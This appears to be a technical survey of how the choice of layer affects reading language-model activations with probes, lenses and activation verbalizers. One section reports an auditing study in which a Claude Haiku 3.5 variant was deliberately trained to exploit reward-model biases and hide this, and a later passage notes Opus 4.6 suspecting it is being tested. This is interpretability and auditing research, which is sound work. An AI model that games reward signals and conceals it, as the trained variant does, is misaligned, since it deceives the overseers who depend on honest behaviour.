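If 𝒱 contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information. For linear readers that predict numbers, it is the fraction of variance explained times the target's total variance.

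Computation can increase usable information, even though it can't increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. An MLP can act like a decryption step. Suppose the stream at one position has two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property is whether they match. The best linear probe, measured by log loss, ignores both and predicts 50%, so the usable information is zero. If an MLP writes the product of the two into a third coordinate, a linear probe can extract the full bit, even though the mutual information is one bit both before and after.

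This explains how a property can become easier to read over many layers even though the last token technically identifies the whole prompt after the first layer. It also means that any measurement of a layer depends on the method used to read it. For example, *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measures usable information at each layer through the logit lens, so a low value at an early layer may mean only that the information is not yet in a format the unembedding can decode.

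Comparing probe scores from two layers can also hide what the deeper layer has gained, because the scores show only the net change. An activation may gain context while the word's identity becomes harder to read from it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a remedy by Hewitt and colleagues (2021), who trained one probe on the embedding and another on the embedding joined to the deeper activation. The second probe's advantage over the first measures what the deeper layer adds. In the older models ELMo and RoBERTa, deeper layers added more to the embeddings than comparing each layer's separate score had suggested.

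### Assembling words from pieces

Combining the pieces of a split word belongs to the first of the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced it to particular steps in Llama-2-7B. They split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". At layer 30 of 32, counting from 0, they compared the activation at the last piece with that of the unsplit word. A cosine similarity near 1 meant that the model had put the word back together. "Poor" scored 0.91, but "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48.

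These two splits have the same last piece, so only attention to the first piece can explain the difference. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on the failed split and replaced one component's output at the last piece with its output from the successful run. If the component carries information about the first piece, the activation at layer 30 should move toward "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, replacing any component before layer 1 had no effect, but replacing the attention output at layer 1, the second block, moved the activation 53% of the way. In other pairs, which shared the first piece and differed in the second, replacing the attention output moved the activation 1% of the way, and replacing the layer 1 MLP output moved it 53%. Attention brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already at that position.

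Two-piece words were mostly assembled by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models tend to assemble a word's prefixes before the full word. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in 12 models, but assembly took one to five layers in those with RoPE and five to ten in those with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2. Reading at 25% of the depth would therefore come after most word assembly in a recent Llama or Qwen model, but might be too early in an older one. The experiments cover only words that also exist as single tokens, so it is unclear whether rare names and technical terms are assembled in the same layers.

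Other readers recover words from the same model at quite different depths. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tried three such readers, which are listed in the table below Busigin and Pinter's result.

| Reader of Llama-2-7B | What it had to recover | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own later blocks | A word artificially split in two | 2 | 80% of the gap closed |
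| Patchscopes | A word that the tokenizer splits | 5–7 | 64% of words repeated correctly |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | Whether the pieces form a real word | 13 (best) | 89% accuracy |
| Logit lens, with the input embeddings | An artificially split word | 15 (best) | Over 80% of words identified |

The tasks differ, so the table is not a controlled comparison of readers, but the first and last rows are more comparable because both concern artificially split words. By layer 2 the activation contains enough for the model's remaining blocks to reconstruct most of the word, but matching it to the word's own embedding works best 13 layers later. Someone who used only the logit lens could easily conclude that word assembly happens in the middle of the network. Patchscopes never recovered 22.6% of the naturally split words from any layer, which Kaplan and colleagues take as a hint that the model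 has no stored representation of them. By the same reasoning as before, Patchscopes may have failed to detect representations that do exist.

### Whether the model forgets the pieces

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tokens making up a word become harder to read as the whole word forms. Linear probes were trained on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours from one activation. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens after the early layers. At the end of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy fell sharply within those layers for both "Star" and "Wars". The same happened at the last token of multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles.

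They called this erasure, but a failed linear probe shows only that less information is linearly usable. They trained their probes on a general sample of text, in which most tokens do not end a name. If the model stores tokens in a different format at the end of a name, these probes could miss them.

Later work by the same group, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), found that wording remains available to the model. It identified some attention heads that copy literal tokens and others that copy whole-word meanings. Disabling the first kind made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. The model could get the literal wording from the positions of the individual tokens, so this does not prove that the last position retains all of them.

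Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, built two linear transformations for activations in Llama-2-7b, one from the weights of the meaning-copying heads and one from those of the token-copying heads. They tested both on analogies, where, for example, the vector for Athens minus Greece plus China should be closest to Beijing. Accuracy was 47% on raw activations and 80% after the meaning-copying transformation. The token-copying transformation worked better on changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". One activation can therefore contain both meaning and surface form, and a comparison of raw vectors mixes the two.

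### When to read an early layer

Early layers are a good choice for reading properties of the word itself. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models across six languages for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form with 80–100% accuracy in the first layers, and accuracy declined with depth. In Turkish, accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Inflection stayed readable at all depths, with accuracy around 90% or above in most languages, so the choice of layer matters little for reading it.

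The high early accuracy for dictionary forms may come from probes memorising which vector goes with which word. Li and Subramani also trained probes on random labels, one for each distinct spelling, and these did nearly as well. Memorisation is harmless if the aim is to identify words that appeared in the training data, but the high accuracy is weak evidence that the model groups "walk" with "walked". For inflection, probes trained on the real labels were 40 to 60 percentage points more accurate than those trained on random ones.

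An early layer can also reveal a problem before the model has finished processing the prompt. Splitting "advanced" into "advance" and "d" leads Llama-2-7B to predict continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" began a new word. Busigin and Pinter trained a linear probe at layer 2 to detect such failures. Given one successful split and one failed split in natural text, the probe ranked them correctly 97% of the time. The test was easier than real use because it included only the best and worst fifths of the words.

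A version of the probe trained on isolated words still ranked 91% of pairs correctly in natural text at layer 2, but did worse in deeper layers, where attention had added context absent from the training examples. An early layer can therefore be the better choice when the property is local and the surrounding text would interfere. In one test, a secret word was also easier to recover from early activations than from later ones. But the method used to read activations has to suit the layer. For example, a verbalizer trained on layer 20 fails on layers 0 and 1.

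The first few layers are a poor place to read properties of the whole prompt, such as whether a request is harmful. The final token's activation may already be different for every prompt, but a linear probe can use only the information that earlier blocks have made linearly readable. The embedding is still a useful baseline. If a probe on the word embeddings, averaged over the prompt, detects harmful requests as well as a probe at layer 15, the layer 15 probe may be relying on vocabulary alone.

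## Reading near the output: what the last layers lose

People who advise against reading the last layers often say that the residual stream collapses there toward the next-token prediction, which can mean at least four things. Activations may align with the unembedding directions of particular tokens; content that the next token doesn't depend on may become harder to read; the variance of the activations may concentrate in a few directions; or the vectors may grow so long that earlier contributions make up only a small part of them. Each claim needs its own measurement, since one can be true where another is false. In the models studied so far, activations do align with output tokens late in the network, but their variance is most concentrated in the middle.

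### What training rewards at the last layer

During training, the loss at each position measures how badly the model predicted the next token there. After the last block, only the final normalisation and the unembedding use the vector at position t, and they use it only to predict token t+1. The loss at any other position t′ doesn't depend on that vector:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}_{t'}}{\partial h_L^{(t)}} = 0 \quad \text{for } t' \neq t$$

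When a story introduces a character called Anna and the model has to predict her name fifty tokens later, it helps to keep information about her at her first mention in the middle layers, because attention can carry it to the later position. After the last block no attention step remains, so training gives the model no incentive to keep information there that is useful only at later positions. One block earlier, the last block's attention can still use that information, and at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, seven blocks remain. The incentive should weaken gradually with depth and disappear only after the last block.

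This explains why nothing preserves such content, but not why a late block would cancel it. One plausible reason is that the unembedding multiplies the whole vector, so leftover content can shift the token scores. That would fit the residual-sharpening stage that Lad and colleagues proposed.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how many layers into a model later tokens still use information from earlier ones. They used four 32-layer models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations of all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length. On questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", doing this in roughly the last 30% of the layers did not harm the models' answers. They also replaced the activation for "Italy" with one for "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made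 in an early layer, but "Rome" when it was made in the last third of the layers.

Other tasks used the earlier positions until later layers. On single-digit arithmetic, random vectors were harmless only in the last 10% of the layers. On SQuAD, where the answer is a span of a given paragraph, Mistral-7B's performance never fully recovered. The depth at which the incentive fades therefore depends on the task and the model. These experiments also measure whether the model uses the information at a position, not whether the information is still there, so "Italy" might remain fully readable at its own position long after the other positions stop using information from it.

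### Alignment with output tokens

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, measured where the stream at a position shifts from representing the current token to representing the next one. They applied the logit lens to 1,000 Wikipedia sequences in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 blocks, and checked whether the five highest-scoring tokens included the current token or the next one. Early-layer activations decoded to the current token and late-layer activations to the next one. Most activations from the layers in between decoded to nothing meaningful.

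A top-five cutoff can make a gradual change look sudden, so they also projected each activation onto the line between the embeddings of the current token (at 0) and the next token (at 1). The changeover came around layer 17, or about 65% of the depth. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed similar changes at somewhat different depths. Tokens in the same sequence can also change over at different layers, so the figure is only an average.

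By this measure, the usual two-thirds depth for NLAs falls close to the changeover in Gemma-2-2B. That doesn't make it a bad choice, because an activation can align with the output without losing information. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes a property of the prompt and the second lies along the direction of the predicted token. If later blocks add (0, 5) to an activation of (1, 0), the result, (1, 5), has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the output direction, but a linear probe can still read the first coordinate exactly.

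### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones. The tuned lens, introduced by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, corrects for this, but it is trained to predict the model's final output. If the model works out an intermediate fact on the way to an answer, this training does little to make the lens show that fact.

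*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens to address both problems. For each layer, it computes the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L^{(t')}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}}\right]$$

where the average is over 1,000 prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t. The derivative describes how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ would alter the final activations at the same and later positions. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. The lens then gives

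$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where W_U is the unembedding. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens can show words that the model might use at some point, as well as the one it is about to produce.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", a token within "crookedly". The top word was "orange" over a range of layers, then changed in the last few layers to "edly", the token that finishes the word. They also found that tuned-lens readouts on prompts involving unspoken intermediate steps tended to skip those steps and show the output.

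They place the useful range at about 38% to 92% of the depth. The readouts below this range were mostly noise. Within it, the same top word tended to persist across neighbouring positions, as a topic or a plan would. Above it, this persistence fell and the lens became much more accurate at predicting the next token. Their main results also held in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a 28-block model, the range would exclude only about the top two blocks at the output end.

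The switch to the next token in the last layers is weaker evidence of lost content than it looks, because the Jacobian lens has to show the next token at the last layer even if "orange" is still encoded in some other form. At that layer, the derivative is the identity for the same position and zero for every later one, so the lens reduces to the logit lens. Also, the part of an activation that the lens can describe as a short list of words never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. We would need probes to find out what happens to the rest near the output.

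The researchers acknowledge that their range might partly reflect the method. They checked the lower end without the lens by mixing the embeddings of two country names, and found that activations began to settle sharply on one country at about the same depth, 38%. The evidence for the upper end comes mainly from measurements made with the lens. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest of them Llama 70B, so anyone can now look for the switch in an open model without computing the matrices.

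### Content the next token doesn't need

Embedding tasks test whether an activation captures a text's meaning, which is usually much more than its next token. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) ran 32 such tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard collection, on every layer of several models. The tasks included sorting customer messages by intent, clustering papers by topic and rating how similar two sentences are. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, both ordinary left-to-right transformers; BERT, an older model that reads in both directions; and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

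In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage was 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tasks on larger left-to-right models and found the best results at 25–75% of the depth, where performance was 10–20% higher than in the early and late layers.

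Some embedding tasks compare vectors directly, so a large component for the next token could lower the score even if no information has been lost. In the (1, 5) example, two prompts with opposite properties but the same predicted token would look nearly identical. A trained probe can ignore that component, so Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' probing results are a better test of whether content becomes harder to read. They trained linear classifiers at every layer on several tasks, including multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy on the science questions peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth and then declined, so some content becomes harder to extract even with a probe trained on the layer it reads.

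The decline is moderate, however, and does not affect every property. Li and Subramani's probes could read a word's inflection at every depth, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probes for question difficulty stayed accurate in later layers. The injectivity argument implies that even the last activation identifies the whole prompt in principle. A failure near the output can also come from the method used to read the layer. When a verbalizer trained on layer 20 fails at layer 27 of 28, the new layer's format may be enough to explain the failure.

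Skean and colleagues also looked at image models, which gives some evidence on the cause. Four models trained to classify images, fill in missing patches or match views of an image improved up to the last layer. A fifth, trained to predict the next patch from left to right, did best at intermediate layers, as language models do. This fits the training-pressure argument if late layers specialise because of next-item prediction. But BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, also did best before its last layer, so left-to-right prediction can't be the whole explanation.

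### Matrix entropy and effective rank

To measure how variance spreads over directions, researchers stack activations into a matrix X, with one row for each token. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ give the squared size of the data along each of its main directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. Skean and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues both use the entropy of these shares:

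$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^{H}$$

The effective rank converts the entropy into a number of directions. Four equal shares of 0.25 give H = ln 4 and an effective rank of 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first contributes 0.030 to the entropy and the other three contribute 0.138 between them. The total is 0.168, and the effective rank is about 1.2 out of 4.

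Published values are hard to compare because definitions vary. Skean and colleagues compute effective rank from the singular values of X, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues. This gives more weight to directions with small eigenvalues, and the same example then scores about 2.2. The numbers here use the eigenvalues instead. Neither calculation subtracts the mean activation first, so a large component shared by every token would also lower the result.

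A single long vector can bring the effective rank down to 1.2 even when the four tokens are easy to distinguish. Suppose their vectors are at right angles to one another. The first has length 9.85 and the others have length 1, so their squared lengths are 97, 1, 1 and 1, which gives the shares in the example. Without the first token, the remaining three have equal shares and an effective rank of 3, the highest possible, and a probe could easily tell them apart.

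### Massive activations and compression in the middle layers

In real models, a few tokens, usually the first and sometimes punctuation or other delimiters, have enormous values in a few coordinates, called massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's vector can grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. If that vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, it accounts for at least 99.9% of the total squared length, and the matrix of token vectors has an effective rank close to 1 whatever the other tokens contain.

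They proved a lower bound for this effect. If M is the squared length of the first vector and R is the sum of the others' squared lengths, the largest eigenvalue satisfies

$$\lambda_1 \ge M + \alpha R$$

Here α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. In the four-token example, M is 97, R is 3 and α is 0, so the bound equals the exact value, 97. In Pythia-410M, the bound was nearly exact throughout the compressed layers, and the M term accounted for almost all of the bound.

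An intervention confirmed that the massive activation causes the compression. In Llama 3 8B, the first block's MLP creates the massive activation. When the researchers deleted that MLP's output at the first token only, entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits through the middle layers instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up the massive activation in more than one stage, and the researchers had to delete all of the contributions to eliminate the compression.

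Skean and colleagues found that entropy falls in the middle layers of left-to-right models and recovers toward the output, and they interpreted the dip as the model filtering out irrelevant detail. They also noticed that the dip appeared mainly after each block's output was added to the residual stream, while the outputs themselves were only mildly compressed. We would expect this if the first token already had a huge vector in the stream. Much of the dip therefore reflects the first token and need not involve any loss at the tokens people usually read.

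Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think compression helps explain why middle layers do best on embedding tasks. Compression and the best embedding scores occur at similar depths, but the deletion experiment tested entropy and attention rather than embedding scores. Either way, the stream expands again in the last layers by this measure, which is the opposite of what "collapse" suggests.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the massive activations to particular steps. One or two early MLPs write the extreme values, which persist because the middle steps change those coordinates very little. One or more steps near the output then cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. Sun and colleagues number the attention and MLP steps separately, so the table converts their numbers to whole blocks, counting from 1.

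| Model | Blocks | Massive activation appears in | Massive activation is cancelled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

In all five models, every depth from 25% to 75% falls between the two events, so the residual stream at a conventional layer contains massive activations at some positions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly reports that these activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

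The late cancellation is also an example of a model removing something that only attention uses. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token when there is nothing useful to fetch, a pattern called an attention sink. Massive activations help produce these sinks by giving the first token nearly the same normalised vector at every layer, and they are no longer needed for this after the last attention step. The timing of the cancellation fits the training-pressure argument, although Sun and colleagues don't test that explanation.

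### Handling the first token

Massive activations cause the most trouble for methods that average over tokens. In a mean over 100 tokens, a first vector 1,000 times as long as the others outweighs the other 99 combined by at least ten to one. This first vector is also nearly the same for every prompt, so averaged activations from unrelated texts will have cosine similarities close to 1. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* by discarding the start token at every layer before comparing descriptions of depressive symptoms in Gemma-3-27B. Their symptom groups were furthest apart after 21 of the 62 blocks, or 34% of the depth.

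Reconstruction scores have the same weakness. If a test set of raw activations includes first tokens, those few vectors can supply almost all of the variance, and a reader that reproduces them can have an FVE close to 1 even if it gets every ordinary token wrong. Rescaling each activation to length one, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do, prevents this. So does leaving out the first token, though other tokens can have massive activations too. A simple precaution is to compare each vector's length with the typical length at its layer before averaging or scoring.

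A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt normally avoids the problem. But chat prompts often end in special formatting tokens, which may be among the exceptions, so the chosen token is worth checking.

### Growing vectors

Ordinary tokens' vectors also become longer with depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the average length of these vectors starts to rise at around 40–60% of the depth and rises sharply in roughly the last 15%. The length of the first token's vector levels off or falls over the same layers, so the ratio of its length to theirs drops from over 1,000 to under 10. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to ordinary vectors growing, while Sun and colleagues emphasise the cancellation of the massive values. Both effects can occur together, and their relative contributions may differ from model to model.

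Suppose an early block writes a contribution of length 10 and no later block changes it. The contribution is 20% as long as the whole vector when the vector has length 50, but only 4% as long once the vector grows to 250. Each later block works on a normalised copy of the stream, and in that copy the contribution is now a fifth as large as before.

A linear probe can compensate for this with larger weights, as long as other contributions don't vary much along the same direction. An NLA, however, is scored on reconstruction. If a contribution is at right angles to the rest of the vector, its share of the squared length falls from 4% to 0.16%, so the NLA could omit it from its description with almost no loss in score. An auditor may therefore miss a faint early signal when using a late-layer NLA, even though a probe at the same layer would still detect it.

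This calculation assumes that earlier content keeps its original size, which may be too pessimistic. Von Strauss found that the separation between prompts stays roughly constant after correcting for vector length, which suggests that later blocks often amplify differences between prompts as the vectors grow. Vector length alone can't show whether particular content has faded.

### When the last layers are the right ones

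The last layers are the natural place to study a model's prediction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the logit lens at every depth and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens that remain plausible. It fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the output, and in several models the sharpest drop came at the end. On multiple-choice questions, the larger models' accuracy through the lens stayed flat until 40–60% of the depth and then rose steeply. Finding out when a model's answer becomes fixed, or whether a late layer replaces an earlier leading answer, requires reading these layers.

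The logit lens takes the least compute and is also adequate in the last several layers, where it agrees closely with the Jacobian lens, so computing a Jacobian adds little. Someone who wants only the final prediction can read it from the model's output probabilities, without using an activation. Some libraries return a normalised version of the last vector, so studying the vector itself requires the raw output of the last block.

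The last few layers are a poor first choice for reading a fact that the model has worked out but isn't about to say, or a property of the whole prompt. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens could find unspoken words up to about 92% of the depth. Linear probes for the science questions had already passed their peak by about 75% of the depth. Avoiding the last tenth of the network is therefore enough for some readings, but others work best well before that.

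## Matching the layer to what you want to recover

Avoiding the first and last few blocks of a 28-block model still leaves about twenty layers, and the best one to read depends on what you want to recover. For example, a word's dictionary form was easiest to probe in the first layers, and science questions in the middle layers.

A reader trained on one layer can fail on another just because the format differs, so the main comparisons here use a separately trained reader for each layer. These readers output text, so they can reveal things nobody thought to build a probe for, but their scores are harder to interpret.

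### An audit that depended on the layer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could help uncover a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The motive concerned reward models, which score a language model's responses during training so that it learns to produce high-scoring ones. If a reward model has a bias, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, the language model can learn to exploit it.

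The variant was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, like the chocolate, and others were dangerous, like a bias against telling people to see a doctor. A second stage of training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor can notice some of the resulting habits just by talking to the model. It is much harder to discover what connects them, which is that the model has learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon and is exploiting them.

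Earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the midpoint of the network, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on that layer. They trained both on generic text that included none of the synthetic documents. But the NLA started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper.

They applied the NLA to nine prompts, at the formatting token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Some prompts were questions about hidden goals, and others, such as a request for an omelette recipe, were meant to trigger one of the habits. Reward-model terms generally became more common in the descriptions as the NLA trained, apart from an unexplained spike about halfway through. The Oxford study appeared by name in some descriptions, even for generic prompts.

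NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned the model's specific biases but did not produce the reward-model terms. This agrees with the earlier work, which found no features for reward-model bias in later layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore list layer sensitivity as a limitation of NLAs, because an NLA that reads one layer misses whatever that layer lacks. An auditor who had followed the two-thirds convention would have seen the chocolate bias but not the reason for it, and the descriptions would not have shown that anything was missing.

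They then gave the midpoint NLA to an auditing agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the target model and inspect its activations. A report counted as a success only if it established that the target knew its biases were a known phenomenon. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned against 22 reports they graded by hand. According to Anthropic's summary, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent prompted the model to display a habit, ran the NLA over the response, and found a description of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

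Most audits still failed, and Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment. The success rates also apply only to the midpoint NLA. An agent using the later layer would probably have done worse by this criterion, because the successes relied on terms that the later NLAs didn't produce. It might have listed individual habits just as well, since the midpoint NLA did not significantly increase the number agents found.

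The SAE read the same layer as the successful NLA, yet the auditing reports cited SAE features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, and none for reward-model bias in general. A tool can therefore give an incomplete picture even at a suitable layer, so the NLAs' failure at two-thirds depth doesn't prove that the concept was absent there. Depth is still the more likely explanation, given the earlier failure to find a feature in later layers.

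The audit suggests that one concept was readable at one depth in one model, and that prior evidence of its location was a better guide than the convention. That is too little evidence to conclude that middle layers represent general concepts and later layers represent particulars. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 reads two-thirds of the way through the network, yet its descriptions include the model's suspicion that it is being tested, which is quite abstract. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of real conversations. Opus 4.6 is a different model, however, so reward-model bias could still follow such a rule in Haiku 3.5.

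### Question answering beyond the midpoint

Karvonen and colleagues chose three depths for their activation oracles, with wide gaps between them. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspected that the best layer lay in one of these gaps because they believed most features occur at 55–80% of the model's depth. They trained oracles on different layers of Qwen3-8B, using 50 million training tokens and three random seeds.

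Layer 22, which they put at 62% of the depth, gave the best results. Its score on AObench, a set of eleven tests they had written for oracles, was 0.025 higher than that of layer 18, the halfway point. The score adjusts for guessing. For comparison, replacing one of the original oracle's training datasets with a better one raised the score by 0.066, from 0.244 to 0.310. The choice between the middle layer and the best one therefore mattered less than half as much as that dataset. (Reading five neighbouring layers at once raised the score further.)

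Bauer and colleagues suggest reading at about 65% of the model's depth as a simple choice, but warn that the best layer may differ by model and application. Because they used only three seeds and the gain was small, their result is better evidence for reading somewhat past the midpoint than for choosing layer 22 over the layers next to it.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports a similar comparison with a different kind of reader. A small network, the adapter, converts one activation into a set of vectors that a language model can take as input. The language model also receives a question, such as "What was this person's profession?", but not the original text, which is at most 64 tokens long. Each layer has its own adapter, so no layer scores worse because its adapter was built for another layer.

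The researchers tested layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 blocks. Answers generally improved from early layers to middle ones. Layer 27, at 75% of the depth, scored highest on two measures of overlap with the reference answers, but the researchers describe the advantage of middle-to-late layers as mild. Repeated training runs in a separate experiment gave nearly identical losses, so chance differences in training may not explain the pattern. But that experiment used a different setting, so it can't establish how reliable the ranking of layers is.

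The two studies may not disagree. Qwen3-8B also has 36 blocks, so the same layer number means the same relative depth in both studies if they count layers the same way. The verbalizer study skipped layers 22 to 26, so its result could still be consistent with a peak at layer 24. The studies' scores also measure different things, so the best layer could really differ even between these closely related models.

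In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) chose another depth after a layer sweep, reading Qwen3-32B at layer 32 of 64. They used an oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had already trained on three depths, including 50% but not 62%. Their choice is sensible for that oracle, but it is weak evidence against using a deeper layer for a newly trained one.

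### What each score rewards

A layer can do well by one standard and badly by another. An NLA's reconstruction score (FVE) is higher when its descriptions capture whatever accounts for most of the variance. Question-answering performance depends on the information the questions ask for. The audit result depended on whether a particular concept appeared in the descriptions at all.

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions were informative. The NLAs read different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a reason not to choose a reader by reconstruction alone. Even within one training run, FVE can rise without much improvement on a particular task. The Opus NLA's accuracy on a classification test rose only from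 83% to 86% during joint training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that the chosen activation lacks the relevant information, in which case more training at the same layer would not help.

The same problem arises within a benchmark that combines several tasks. Suppose one task asks for the topic of a text and another asks what answer the model will give, with these invented scores:

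| Layer | Topic | Model's answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 22 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Layer 22 has the best average but is not the best layer for either task. AObench includes tests as different as finding a secret word, detecting flattery and predicting the result of a sum, so its peak at layer 22 is a good reason to start there with a general-purpose oracle. Someone who only wants to find secret words should compare layers on that task alone.

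*Universal Activation Verbalizer* scored answers by how many words or characters they shared with a reference answer, which can reward a wrong answer on the right topic. In one example, the text said that Syria had pulled its security forces out of several places in Lebanon, but the reader answered that Lebanese security forces were moving into a refugee camp. Two language models judged a larger sample of answers. On fact questions, they rated 64–70% of answers as at least partly right about the topic but only 24–30% as at least partly right about the details. Layer 27's lead in the study may therefore reflect better recovery of topics, and names and dates may not be easiest to read there.

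When asked yes-or-no questions, oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" to everything, even when they assign "Yes" a higher probability in cases where "Yes" is correct. On a test for flattery, Bauer and colleagues measured the original oracle's accuracy at 0.50, which is chance, but its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.83. AUC is the probability that the oracle scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Comparing layers by AUC instead of accuracy therefore avoids the risk of mistaking a badly placed threshold for missing information.

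Comparisons between layers also need to use the same token positions at every layer. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last token's activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. If a study read one token at layer 18 and 50 at layer 22, a gain from the extra tokens could be mistaken for an effect of the layer.

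### Good scores from the text alone

Text inversion, in which a reader reconstructs the text and answers from it, can make a layer look better than it is. Suppose the prompt includes "17 × 23" and the question asks for the product. A reader that recovers the expression from layer 5 can do the multiplication itself, so layer 5 will look as good as layer 20 even if the model doesn't compute 391 until layer 20. The text may be easiest to recover at a different depth from the one where the model has worked out the answer.

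A simple formula makes the problem clearer. Let s be the probability that the reader finds the answer itself in the activation at layer ℓ. Let t be the probability that it recovers enough of the text to work out the answer. If the two are independent, the reader's accuracy is

$$P_\ell = s_\ell + (1 - s_\ell)\,t_\ell$$

At an early layer with s = 0 and t = 0.6, accuracy is 0.6. At a deeper layer with s = 0.5 and t = 0.2, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is also 0.6. The scores are equal although only the deeper layer contains answers that the model itself has computed. If t at the early layer were 0.7, the early layer would score higher.

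More capable readers are more prone to this. Given the injectivity result, a reader with unlimited ability could answer almost any question whose answer is determined by the prompt from any layer after the first block, so its accuracy wouldn't show where the model computes the answer. A linear probe can't multiply two numbers encoded in an activation, so its accuracy curve is less vulnerable, though it can still pick up words in the prompt that happen to correlate with the correct label.

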